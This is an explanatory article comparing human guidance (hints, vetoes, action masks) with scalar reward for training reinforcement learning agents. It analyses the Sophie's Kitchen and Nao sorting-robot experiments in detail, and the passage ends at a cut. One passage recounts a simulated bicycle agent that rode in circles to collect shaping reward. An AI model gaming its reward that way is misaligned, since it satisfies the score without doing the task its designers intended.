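# Human guidance versus scalar reward in training reinforcement learning agents

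## Reward and guidance: two ways to teach a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by taking actions and observing the results. These results include a scalar reward, a single number that rates the agent's last action or the state it led to. The number usually comes from the task itself (environment reward), such as +1 when a robot reaches its charging station and 0 otherwise. Learning from such numbers alone can be very slow. The idea of letting people help dates back to at least 1959, when John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told.

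A person can help a learning agent in two main ways. She can score what the agent has just done, with a number or a simple good-or-bad judgement, which is called human reward or feedback. Or she can narrow the actions the agent will consider before it acts, which is called guidance. In their survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) found that some researchers use "guidance" for every kind of interactive teaching, others for any human input that biases what the agent tries, and others only for the suggestion of a limited set of actions. The experiments that compare guidance with reward mostly use the last, narrowest sense.

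### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers usually write the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is whatever the agent needs to know about its situation to choose an action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its example. The state is the current screen image or a short stack of recent ones, the actions are the moves available to the player's character, and the reward is the game score. Points are so rare in this game that it became one of the standard hard cases.

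A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent needs a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, and many algorithms look for one by estimating Q-values. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A low-utility action is one whose true Q-value is well below that of the best action in the same state. Much of the benefit of guidance comes from helping the agent avoid such actions.

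Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989, corrects the estimate after every action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, and lands in a new state s′. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate. The bracketed expression is an error, equal to the return the agent now expects minus the return it expected before.

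A small example shows how slowly a reward affects the Q-values of earlier steps. Suppose an agent receives +1 for opening a door and nothing for anything else, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all Q-values at 0. The first time it opens the door, the Q-value of opening rises to 0.5, but the Q-value of walking up to the door stays at 0. On the next attempt, walking up to the door leads to a state whose best Q-value is 0.5, so the Q-value of that step rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. Each further attempt extends the effect about one step further back.

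Before the first reward, there is no reward information to propagate, and the agent depends on exploration, which means trying actions whose value is still uncertain. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but picks at random with a small probability ε. Another rule, softmax, gives every action some chance of being chosen, with higher chances for higher Q-values. Both rules rely on the Q-values, so while these are all equal, neither gives the agent a reason to prefer one action over another.

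### Before the action or after it

Najar and Chetouani identify four points where a person can intervene in this loop: the reward function, the value function (the Q-values), the policy and the individual decision.

The simplest way to use human reward is to add it to the environment reward, so that r in the update is the sum of the two. A variant fits a model that predicts how the person would score each action, then adds the prediction with a weight that shrinks over time. Other researchers argue that a person who says "good" has already taken the future into account. They treat the person's judgement as direct evidence of the action's value and set γ to zero so that the agent does not count the future twice. In all of these methods, the agent acts first, and the human signal then changes what it learns from the action.

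Guidance influences which action a the agent chooses and can leave the update formula unchanged. The guided agent still computes its Q-values from environment reward, but its experience contains fewer low-utility actions.

Human teachers do not always keep reward and guidance separate. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, report that people who trained a simulated robot in a kitchen game used the reward signal to steer its next actions as well as to rate its past ones. Q-learning processes both signals the same way, so if a teacher gives +1 to encourage the next move, the update credits the move before it.

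Timing is also separate from content. Corrective feedback comes after the action, like a score, but it identifies the action the agent should have taken. *CueLearner* (2025) uses a related method, in which the trainer indicates how the last action should have differed. If an experiment finds an advantage for guidance, the cause may therefore be its earlier timing or its richer content, and researchers can distinguish the two only by varying them separately.

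### Forms of guidance, from a hint to an order

The weakest form of guidance is pointing at an object, such as a door or a bowl. The agent then considers the actions that involve that object and chooses among them. A veto is firmer, because the teacher forbids the action the agent is about to take and the agent must pick another. Action advice is the firmest, because the teacher names one action and leaves the agent no choice. Firmer guidance does not necessarily rule out more actions. Vetoing one of seven actions leaves six, while pointing at the right object may leave two.

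A program can also forbid actions. Action pruning, or masking, prevents the agent from taking certain actions in a given state. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) explains that the mask usually filters out irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe actions before the agent picks one from the rest. Designers write these masks by hand, using their knowledge of the task, or train a model to produce them.

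Masks can also be soft. In work on automated cyber defence, *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) multiplies the agent's probability for each action by 1 if the teacher recommends the action and by a smaller number c if not. Keeping c at 0 would give a hard mask, but the experimenters raised c step by step to 1, at which point the teacher had no influence.

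### Seven actions, one of them right

Suppose an agent is in a state with seven available actions. One is correct, and the other six return the agent to the same state, where it can try again.

An agent that chooses blindly succeeds with probability 1/7 on each try and needs 7 tries on average. (If N is the average, then N = 1 + (6/7)N, because the agent uses one try and starts over with probability 6/7. This gives N = 7.) About 34% of such agents, (6/7)⁷, still have no success after seven tries. An agent that never repeats an error is equally likely to find the right action on any try from the first to the seventh, so it needs (1 + 2 + … + 7)/7 = 4 tries on average. If guidance leaves two actions, one of them right, an agent that chooses blindly between them needs 2 tries on average. If the teacher names the right action, the agent needs only 1.

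A reward that penalizes errors is enough to produce the improvement from 7 to 4, without any guidance. When a Q-learning agent starts with all its Q-values at 0, a reward of 0 for a wrong action leaves them unchanged, so the agent does not learn to avoid that action. A reward of −1 lowers the action's Q-value below zero, so the agent then chooses actions it has not tried, except for occasional random moves. A guided agent will therefore look better when the baseline agent is not penalized for errors.

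A veto in this setting shifts the work of catching errors to the teacher. Suppose the agent announces each choice, the teacher blocks the wrong ones, and the agent remembers what she blocked. The agent still proposes 4 actions on average, and the teacher has to block 3 of them so that it carries out only the right one.

A soft mask falls between blind choice and a hard mask. With two recommended actions and c = 0.2, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the agent picks each recommended action with probability 1/3 and each of the others with probability 1/15. It needs 3 tries on average if the right action is one of the two recommended, and 15 if the teacher has made a mistake. Under a hard mask, the agent would never succeed after such a mistake.

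These gaps widen when reward comes late. Suppose an agent must pass through five such states in a row, any wrong action ends the attempt, and reward comes only at the end. An agent choosing at random succeeds in an average of one attempt out of 7⁵, or 16,807, and learns nothing until it does. If guidance leaves two actions in each state, one attempt in 32 succeeds.

### What a judgement conveys and what a named action conveys

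When the teacher answers a wrong first try with "bad", she rules out one of the seven actions and leaves six. Identifying the right action among seven takes about 2.8 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The teacher supplies all 2.8 bits if she names the action. If she only judges the first try good or bad, she supplies about 0.6 bits on average, because the answer is usually "bad", which the agent could have guessed.

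A scalar reward can be more fine-grained than a yes or no, since −100 is worse than −1. But it evaluates only the action the agent took and doesn't show whether another would have been better. "Good" has the same limitation when several actions are acceptable, so the agent may settle on the first one that earns approval.

Guidance that names an action gives no information about how bad the alternatives are, so an agent that always obeys never finds out. It also seems to apply only to the state in which it was given. In an experiment reported in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an expert supplied either the preferred action alone or the action together with the features of the state that justified it. Agents with either kind of advice learned faster than an agent with none, and those that also received the reasons converged faster still, because they could apply the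 advice to other states with the same features.

Guidance also requires the trainer to know what the agent should do. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who often cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still judge the performance usefully. For tasks like that, a score may be the only feedback the trainer can honestly give. *CueLearner* presents its relative feedback as a middle course that is more informative than a score but just as easy to give, since the trainer need not supply the best action.

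### Adding guidance is a different test from replacing reward

Most studies compare an agent that learns from reward plus guidance with an agent that learns from reward alone. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) is typical. The researchers first ran an unadvised agent on a 12-by-12 grid with four possible moves. They then ran agents advised by a program standing in for a human teacher, which gave advice on either every cell or only the holes and the goal, about 20% of the map. In further runs, a single person advised on 10% or 5% of the cells. The researchers tuned the learning settings in favour of the unadvised agent, which made the test of guidance stricter. All the agents received reward from the environment.

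Comparing agents trained on reward alone with agents trained on both reward and guidance can show that guidance is a useful addition to reward, but not that it could replace reward, because every agent receives reward. An agent with two sources of information can be expected to outperform an agent with one, so the more informative results are the size of the gain and the amount of teaching it took. Testing replacement would require a group trained on guidance alone. An agent in that group would have no reward r to use in its update, so it could not learn meaningful Q-values. It would have to store the teacher's choices and copy them, which is imitation learning, and it would have no basis for choosing an action in states where the teacher had never given guidance.

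"Replacing reward" can also mean replacing the environment's reward with human judgement. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes settings with no environment reward, where researchers train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. The agent still learns from a scalar score, so success in these settings is no evidence about guidance.

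Many of these experiments use reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) defines this as adding an auxiliary reward F to the environment reward R during training, so that the agent learns from R + F. The trained agent is still judged on R alone.

### What the studies measure

Researchers use at least six measures of success, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

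| Measure | What the researchers count |
|---|---|
| Trials | Attempts at the whole task, usually until the agent can do it |
| Actions | Single steps, over all of training or up to the first success |
| Failures | Attempts or actions that end badly, such as a lost game |
| States visited | Different situations the agent has met |
| Final success | How often, or how well, the trained agent does the task |
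| Teacher effort | Signals, minutes or attention that the person gives |

The number of states visited is the hardest measure to interpret. A low count may mean that the agent went straight to the goal, or that it will fail as soon as something pushes it off the path it learned.

Counting signals can understate a teacher's effort. A takeover, in which a robot's operator briefly takes control, may count as one signal, but *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that most such systems leave the operator to watch the robot, judge when to step in and produce the correction. The number of signals also depends on the algorithm. According to *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), most methods that combine advice with neural networks apply a piece of advice to the current state and then discard it, so the teacher must repeat it.

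Some studies report cumulative reward, the sum over all of training, which combines how fast an agent learns with how good its final policy is. For example, suppose one agent earns 0.9 per trial from the start, and another earns nothing for 100 trials and 1.0 per trial after that. After 500 trials the first agent leads 450 to 400, even though its policy has been worse since trial 101. After 2,000 trials it trails 1,800 to 1,900.

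Faster learning therefore does not imply a better final policy, and in simple tasks there is a theoretical reason to expect no difference. Q-learning converges to the true Q-values regardless of how the agent chooses its actions, provided that it keeps a separate Q-value for every state and action, continues to try each of them, and lowers its learning rate suitably. Guidance that only changes the order in which the agent tries actions will get it there sooner. An unguided agent with enough time will learn an equally good policy, but a study that stops early will miss this.

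Guidance that stops an agent from exploring can leave it worse off. A standard test of exploration, which involves no teacher, shows the danger using 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each. Agents that always took the action with the highest estimated reward so far improved slightly faster at the very start than agents that also explored. They then levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, when about 1.55 was possible, and found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, their first samples of the best action were disappointing, and they never went back to it. A teacher who steers an agent away from an action too early can produce the same result.

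Added reward can also spoil the final policy. Bahrpeyma describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in circles collecting it. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies stay best if the extra reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a fixed score. According to Bahrpeyma, this guarantee applies only to added reward, not to guidance, so pruning needs a separate theory of which actions a program can safely remove.

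## Sophie's Kitchen: the 2006 test of guidance added to reward

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which a player trains a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built it at the MIT Media Lab to find out how non-experts in machine learning would teach a reinforcement learning agent. At first, players had only a reward channel. Most tried to send hints through it, so Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate channel for hints. The comparison between the two versions was an early test of guidance added to reward. Other researchers repeated the game with 40 people in 2017 and have also tried guidance on a sorting robot. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's 2006 doctoral thesis, describes the rules and results in detail.

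### The kitchen and its rules

The kitchen has a shelf, a table and an oven, arranged in a ring, and five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The agent can move left or right, pick up an object at its location, put down the object it is holding, or use that object on another one at the same location. It can hold only one object at a time. Every attempt starts with the agent and all the objects at the shelf. To bake the cake, the agent has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz and Breazeal estimate that the task has about 10,000 states, with 2 to 7 actions available in each. The agent has seven at the start, when it can move in either direction or pick up any of the five objects.

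The agent learns by standard Q-learning, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. After a disastrous mistake, such as putting the eggs in the oven, the agent receives a reward of −1, the attempt ends, and everything goes back to the shelf. Thomaz also gave the agent a reward of −0.04 in any state short of the goal, to encourage short recipes. The player can add a reward at any moment by dragging the mouse, upwards for a green bar and downwards for a red one. The length of the bar sets the reward's value, between −1 and 1. The game continues while she draws, and if she sends two rewards within one step, the agent receives only the later one.

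The player's rewards for good steps along the way matter a great deal here, because the reward for the finished cake comes so late. One successful recipe that Thomaz lists takes 28 actions. With γ = 0.75, a reward of 1 for the last action is worth only 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, at the first. The final reward alone would therefore give even an agent with perfect Q-values almost no reason to begin by picking up the bowl.

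### Eighteen players with only a reward channel

In the first study, 18 people from the MIT campus trained the agent in the laboratory. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average. They played for as long as they thought necessary, and part of their payment depended on how well the agent then baked the cake alone. According to Thomaz and Breazeal, all but one taught the agent the task, although a software error interrupted four sessions.

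The game let players attach a reward to a single object by clicking on it, and the instructions presented this as a way to tell Sophie what the feedback was about. The learning algorithm applied every reward to the agent's last step, whether or not it was attached to an object, so the object rewards only showed the experimenters what players had in mind. A player who meant them as feedback would normally have chosen the object that the agent had just used, but 8 of the 18 players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to that object.

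Thomaz then looked at a less ambiguous case, the rewards that players gave to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Both objects start there empty, and no sensible recipe puts them back empty, so a positive reward cannot be praise for something the agent has done with the object. It makes sense only as a hint to pick the object up next. Fifteen of the 18 players gave rewards to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, but the count does not separate positive rewards from negative ones, which might have been complaints that the agent had put the object back. In interviews, however, many players said they had used object rewards to indicate which object the agent should or should not use next, which supports Thomaz's reading.

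Q-learning credits such a hint to the move before it, so the hint can reinforce a mistake. If the agent has just put the flour back on the shelf unused and the player then gives the bowl a reward of +1, the Q-value of putting the flour back rises by about 0.3. Many players noticed that object rewards had no special effect. They told the experimenters that these rewards "did not seem to be working" and used them less as training went on.

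### A click that narrows the choice

For the second version, Thomaz removed the object rewards and gave hints their own mouse button. A left-button drag still sends a reward. A right click on an object now sends guidance, and the agent uses it as follows:

1. The agent waits 1.5 seconds for a click.
2. If the player clicks on an object, the agent chooses at random among the available actions that involve that object. If she does not, it chooses at random among the actions with the highest Q-values, treating values that lie close together as equal.
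3. The agent carries out the action and waits briefly for a reward.
4. It updates the Q-value of the action by the usual formula.

How much a click narrows the choice depends on the situation. At the start of an attempt, a click on the bowl leaves one action out of seven, picking up the bowl, so it has the same effect as naming the action. If the agent is at the table holding the flour, with only the bowl in front of it, it can move left, move right, put down the flour, or use the flour on the bowl. A click on the bowl then leaves only the last action, while a click on the flour leaves the last two. The agent chooses between those two at random, even if one already has a higher Q-value.

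Players cannot point to a movement, because moving left or right involves no object. Ten of the 28 steps in Thomaz's recipe are movements. At those steps the player cannot give guidance, and the agent chooses an action using its Q-values.

Guidance restricts the agent to actions involving the object the player clicks on, so it removes low-utility actions only if the player chooses the object well. An agent that stands at the oven holding the eggs can move left, move right or put the eggs in the oven, which is a disaster. If it chooses at random, it causes the disaster one time in three. If the player clicks on the eggs, putting them in the oven is the only action left. The algorithm cannot overrule a bad click, however much the agent has already learned about the oven.

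A click also adds nothing to the reward r. Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and the player guides the agent to pick up the bowl but sends no reward afterwards. The agent receives only the −0.04, so the Q-value of picking up the bowl falls to 0.3 × (−0.04) = −0.012, while the six untried actions stay at 0. The next time the agent faces this choice without help, it is more likely to try one of those six, unless the algorithm treats so small a difference as a tie. A player who guided perfectly but never gave a reward would have to wait for the value of the finished cake to propagate back through all 28 steps. Guidance in this game therefore supplements human reward and could hardly replace it.

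### One expert, twenty agents

Thomaz first measured how much guidance could help under the best conditions. Acting as the expert teacher, she trained ten agents with reward alone and ten with reward and guidance, on a shortened task that left out the stirring. She gave every agent a positive or negative reward after each action. For the agents in the guidance group, she also pointed to the right object at every opportunity.

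| Average per agent, expert teacher | Reward only | Reward and guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 6.4 | 4.5 | −30% |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | −39% |
| Failed trials | 4.4 | 2.3 | −48% |
| Failed trials before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | −45% |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | −40% |

All five differences are statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which detect only differences in the expected direction, but the results would also be significant at the usual 5% level on a two-tailed test.

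Agents needed fewer trials with guidance because they failed about two fewer times each. Subtracting the failed trials from all trials leaves about two successes per agent either way, 2.0 without guidance and 2.2 with it.

Guidance probably did not save the teacher much work. Without it, she sent one reward per action, or about 152 signals per agent. With it, she sent about 93 rewards plus the clicks. If she clicked on about two-thirds of the steps, roughly the share of recipe steps that involve an object, she made about 60 clicks, again for a total of about 150 signals. On this estimate, the agent learned from fewer actions because it received more signals per action.

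The expert test has the advantage that the same person taught every agent and followed the same rule for giving rewards. But she was the only teacher, and the variation among the 20 runs comes largely from the agents' random choices, so the p-values do not indicate how guidance would work for other teachers. She had also designed the guidance channel and hoped for a particular result. Thomaz reasonably presents the figures as a theoretical best case.

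### Ordinary players with and without guidance

In the main test, Thomaz and Breazeal compared 11 non-experts who could send both rewards and guidance with 17 who could send only rewards. The players taught the full task, including the stirring.

| Average per player | Reward only | Reward and guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 28.52 | 14.6 | −49% |
| Actions | 816.44 | 368 | −55% |
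| Failed trials | 18.89 | 11.8 | −38% |
| Failed trials before the first success | 18.7 | 11 | −41% |
| Different states visited | 124.44 | 62.7 | −50% |
| Share of time in useful states | 60.3% | 72.4% | +12.1 points |

Thomaz counts a state as useful if it lies on a path from the start to the finished cake that never repeats a state and is at most 25% longer than the shortest path. The last row therefore shows that guided agents wandered less, which the count of states alone could not show. All the differences are again significant on one-tailed tests (p < 0.01).

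Guided agents had fewer failed trials, but a larger proportion of their trials failed, about 81% compared with about 66% without guidance (calculated by dividing the averages). This is because guided players carried on for much less time after their first success. The unguided agents first baked a cake on about their 20th trial and then had about nine more trials, nearly all of them successful. The guided agents first succeeded on about their 12th trial and then had between two and three more. Overall, the guided group had 14 fewer trials, about eight fewer before the first success and six fewer after it. In the expert's sessions, guidance reduced the number of trials only before the first success.

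Guidance easily explains the reduction in training before the first success, because it helps the agent find a recipe. The reduction afterwards could be because guided agents needed fewer repetitions to learn the recipe, perhaps having visited fewer irrelevant states, or because their teachers stopped sooner. The thesis describes the figures as the trials needed to learn the task, but the player decided when training was over, and an agent that follows every click can look more competent than it is. It may bake a cake because the player pointed to each object in turn, and still have poor Q-values in states where it has always had help.

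When a player declared the training finished, the agent had to bake the cake alone, and the result counted towards the player's payment. The experimenters could have used these final runs to compare the two groups of agents, but the tables give no figures from them. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page says that an agent designed around people's teaching habits learns "more quickly and effectively". The published measures support "quickly" and also show fewer failures along the way, but none of them compares the two groups' final policies.

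### What else differed between the groups

Thomaz recruited the guided players after the first study, by email from the same campus. The companion paper on the first 18 players lists the guidance channel as a planned change for a second version of the game, which confirms the order. The thesis mentions no random assignment for this comparison, although Thomaz assigned players at random in later web studies. According to the thesis appendix, the guided players also read shorter instructions, which she had written for the web version. The groups could therefore have differed in experience, motivation or understanding of the game before anyone clicked on an object.

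It is also unclear who the 17 unguided players were. Their number matches the 17 people who succeeded in the first study, but the averages do not fit a group of that size. Seventeen whole numbers cannot average 124.44, since a total of 2,115 states gives 124.41 and 2,116 gives 124.47. All five averages of counts in the reward-only column would fit a group of 27, but the statistical tests have 26 degrees of freedom, which fits 28 people across both groups. Either the group was larger than reported or the table contains an error. The differences between the groups are too large to be explained by rounding, but the p-values are less reliable than their small size suggests.

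The second version's agent also paused for 1.5 seconds before an action to wait for guidance, while the first version's agent, as Thomaz describes it, did not. The pause gave players more time to watch the kitchen and think, which could have improved their rewards as well as their clicks. It also means that counting actions overstates the time saved. The thesis says that the first laboratory version took about 30 minutes, or 2.2 seconds per action if a session had 816 actions. At that pace, 368 actions with an extra 1.5 seconds each would take about 23 minutes. Guided sessions would then have been about a quarter shorter, with 55% fewer actions.

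The removal of object rewards may matter most for interpreting the result. If the unguided players used the first version of the game, many of them were sending hints that the algorithm treated as judgements of the last action, as in the example of the flour. The guided players could send the same hints by right-clicking, which did not distort the Q-values. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cleaner rewards and some from the narrowing of actions. A third group, whose right clicks were recorded but not passed to the agent, could have separated the two effects. Giving that group the 1.5-second pause would also have controlled for timing.

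Guidance probably still had an effect. In the expert test, the teacher and her rewards stayed the same, and the agent took 39% fewer actions with guidance. It is clear how guidance could do this, since one click can narrow seven possible actions to one. But the 55% reduction among ordinary players came from several changes to the game made together, and we don't know how much of it was due to guidance.

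### Gaze: showing the teacher where help is needed

A teacher who cannot see the agent's Q-values does not know when a hint would be useful. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an earlier paper with the same title as the thesis, had proposed that an agent could use gesture, gaze and hesitation to show a teacher its internal state. Thomaz tested gaze in a version of the game that people played on the web. Before each action, the agent finds all the actions that share the highest Q-value, again treating close values as equal, and looks for one second at the object involved in each, so it looks at one object when it has a single best action and at four in turn when four actions are tied.

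The web version had a simpler task, with no spoon or bowl and at most five actions to choose from. Thomaz randomly assigned players to a version that combined guidance with either gaze or a fixed pause, and the comparison covers 53 people. She defined low uncertainty as the agent having three or fewer equally good actions, and high uncertainty as three or more. Gaze lowered the share of clicks at low uncertainty from 85% to 79% and raised the share at high uncertainty from 36% to 48%.

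These percentages add up to more than 100 because a choice among exactly three actions counts in both categories. Separating the overlap gives a clearer picture:

| Equally good actions when the player clicked | Fixed pause | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

Players shifted some of their guidance to moments when the agent had more options, but more than half still went to moments when it had only one or two. The increase in guidance at high uncertainty has a one-tailed p-value of 0.027, which would just miss the 5% threshold on a two-tailed test.

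Thomaz concludes that gaze helped players give guidance when the agent needed it, but the design does not exclude the simpler explanation that players had more time to click at those moments. The agent with gaze looked at each object for a second, so it waited longer when it had more options. In the other version, the agent waited equally long before every action. A fairer control would have varied the waiting time in the same way without gaze. The comparison also covers only when players clicked, so it leaves open whether better-timed guidance made the agents learn faster.

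Showing the teacher what the agent may do next also lets the teacher reward an action before the agent takes it. The players in the first study wanted to do this, and the guidance channel gave them a substitute. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* instead describes a change to TAMER, an algorithm that learns from human reward, that let a robot named Nexi learn from feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. A teacher can punish the robot for intending to do something dangerous, and the robot learns to avoid the action without ever carrying it out. This feedback comes before the action, like guidance, but is a score, like reward, so it fits neither of the two usual categories.

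### A separate target for encouragement

Players also put meanings other than hints into their rewards. In the first study, 69.8% of all rewards were positive, and most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when the agent was still making many mistakes. Some said in interviews that they expected the agent to learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and Breazeal suspected that players were also trying to motivate it, as they would a person. But Q-learning processes encouragement given after a mistake as a positive reward for the mistake.

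Thomaz and Breazeal planned a version in which players could encourage the agent without judging its last action. According to MacQuarrie (2012), who summarizes their 2008 article, players could direct a reward at the robot itself rather than at the kitchen in general, and the numbers of positive and negative rewards then evened out. This is what one would expect if much of the earlier surplus of positive rewards had been encouragement, though MacQuarrie gives no figures for the size of the change or its effect on learning. The finding identifies another source of error in the guidance experiment's reward-only baseline. Players with only one channel may use it to judge, steer and encourage the agent, but the algorithm treats all three as judgements.

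### Undo: letting a bad score change the next action

A second possible reason for the shortage of negative rewards is that a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to punishment, so players may have concluded that it was ignoring them. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that a teacher who says "no" disapproves of what the agent has done and also wants the agent to do something about it.

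In the undo version of the game, the agent acts on both meanings. After a reward below −0.25, it updates the Q-value as usual and then reverses its last action if it can. It moves back after a movement, puts down what it has picked up, or picks up what it has put down. It cannot reverse the use of one object on another, such as adding flour to a bowl. The player needs no extra button, because her negative reward also determines the agent's next action and so serves as a simple form of guidance.

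Thomaz tested this on the web with 97 people, using the shorter task and random assignment. Both groups could send only rewards.

| Average per player | Ordinary agent | Agent with undo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed trials | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% |
| Failed trials before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 | −40% |
| Actions up to the first success | 208.86 | 164.93 | −21% |
| Actions in all | 255.68 | 224.2 | −12% |
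| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | −13% |

The difference in total actions is not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but the other differences are. The agents with undo reached their first success about 44 actions sooner than the agents without it. They then took about 12 more actions than those agents to finish training, which reduced their overall advantage.

Undo reduced failures by 37%, almost the same as the 38% in the guidance experiment, and the undo study was better designed, with random assignment and more than three times as many players. Undo reduced the number of actions far less, by 12% against 55%. The tasks differed in length, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the pattern fits what the two signals do. A click on the right object gives the agent a better action at once, which saves much more searching than undo, which takes the agent back one step and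 leaves it to find a better action itself.

Avoiding disasters needs less information. Putting the eggs in the oven ends the attempt, but the agent has to pick them up and carry them there first. A player who sees it arrive at the oven can send a negative reward that turns it around before the last step.

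## A sorting robot: does guidance help more when the task is larger?

Sophie was a simulation, so her actions took only a second or two. Suay and Chernova (2011) moved the kitchen game's interface and learning algorithm to a physical robot, a Nao humanoid that sorted small objects into two cups, in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They also varied the size of the state space, the set of all states the robot can tell apart, and concluded that guidance helps more when the state space is larger. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), repeats this conclusion. Suay's thesis (2016) describes the experiment in detail, and its numbers only partly support the conclusion.

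### What a click leaves open

The Nao sits at a table with a left, a middle and a right zone, and a cup at each side. Magnetic objects appear in front of it one at a time, some plain and some patterned, and it has to learn which kind goes in which cup. Its left hand reaches only the left and middle zones, and its right hand only the middle and right, so it must use the correct hand for each cup. It has eleven actions: taking a picture of the object, and five for each hand (pick up, put down, drop, move left and move right). The shortest successful sort takes four actions: take a picture, pick up, move to the side and drop.

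The teacher watches through a webcam and gives all the reward, since the task produces none. The teacher gives a hint by clicking on one of five marked regions.

| Region clicked | Actions left, out of 11 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Left zone | 2 | Left hand: move left, drop |
| Middle zone | 5 | Either hand: pick up, put down; take a picture |
| Right zone | 2 | Right hand: move right, drop |
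| Left shoulder | 5 | Everything the left hand can do |
| Right shoulder | 5 | Everything the right hand can do |

No region stands for a single action, because Suay and Chernova thought a hint that left only one action would amount to a demonstration. The robot would stop exploring, its policy could be no better than the teacher's choices, and it would be poorly prepared for states it had not met in training. A click can still leave only one action, because the robot also discards physically impossible actions. If it is holding an object in its left hand over the left zone, it cannot move that hand further left, so a click on the left zone leaves only the drop.

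Even a vague hint seems to provide most of the benefit of naming the action. Under the assumptions of the earlier seven-action example, a robot that never repeats an error needs 6 tries on average to find the right one of eleven actions without a hint, 3 if a hint leaves five actions, 1.5 if it leaves two, and 1 if the teacher names the action. Narrowing eleven actions to five therefore saves three tries, while narrowing two to one saves only half a try. The experiment did not test this, because every guided session used the same five regions. The factors that Suay says still need study include the number of actions a hint leaves.

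### The rule for choosing actions

In the first version of the program, the robot chose actions at random, favoring those with higher Q-values. In preliminary runs it took more than 80 minutes to learn even the easier form of the task. Suay and Chernova then switched to ε-greedy action selection, and in the main experiment the robot learned the same task in 18 minutes without guidance and 14 with it. The rule for choosing actions therefore seems to have mattered far more than guidance did, though the 80-minute figure comes only from informal testing.

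The Q-values show why the first rule was slow. Every Q-value starts at 0.5, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. If the robot takes the right action and receives a reward of 1, that action's Q-value rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.5), or about 0.76, while the other ten actions' Q-values stay at 0.5. If the chances were proportional to the Q-values, the robot would choose the right action only 13% of the time when it next had the choice. With ε at 0.1, the ε-greedy rule chooses it 91% of the time.

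The starting value of 0.5 also helps the unguided robot. An action's value drops from 0.5 to about 0.46 when it earns no reward, so the robot tries something else next time even if the teacher has not punished the action. The reward-only condition was therefore a reasonably strong baseline.

The new rule also applies to guided choices. Sophie picked at random among the actions a click allowed, but the Nao usually picks the one with the highest Q-value, so it can use what it has learned to interpret a vague hint.

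### Two state spaces and one teacher

The experiment tested a small and a large state space, each with and without guidance, with three sessions for each of the four conditions. In the small condition, the robot's program classified each object as plain or patterned by counting distinctive points in the picture. These two classes, combined with the positions of the hands and the object, give 360 states. In the large condition, the program described each object by four coarse measurements: the number of distinctive points, the smoothness, the entropy (a measure of how varied the image is) and the area. These have 36 possible combinations instead of two, which raises the total to 6,480 states.

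The larger task required the same short sequence of actions as the smaller one, but the robot had to learn the sequence separately for each way an object could look. It kept separate Q-values for every state, so what it learned from a plain green magnet did not carry over to a plain yellow one.

Suay did all the teaching, after many practice runs, and followed a fixed rule. Suay gave a reward for each of the robot's first 20 actions, along with a hint in the guided sessions, then stayed silent until the robot made a mistake and resumed for five actions. A session ended when the robot had sorted three objects into each cup without help. This fixed endpoint is a clear improvement on the kitchen game, in which players decided for themselves when the agent had learned enough. However, the experiment therefore measures only how quickly the robot reached a set standard, and cannot show whether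 guidance produced a better final policy.

### Larger savings on two measures out of three

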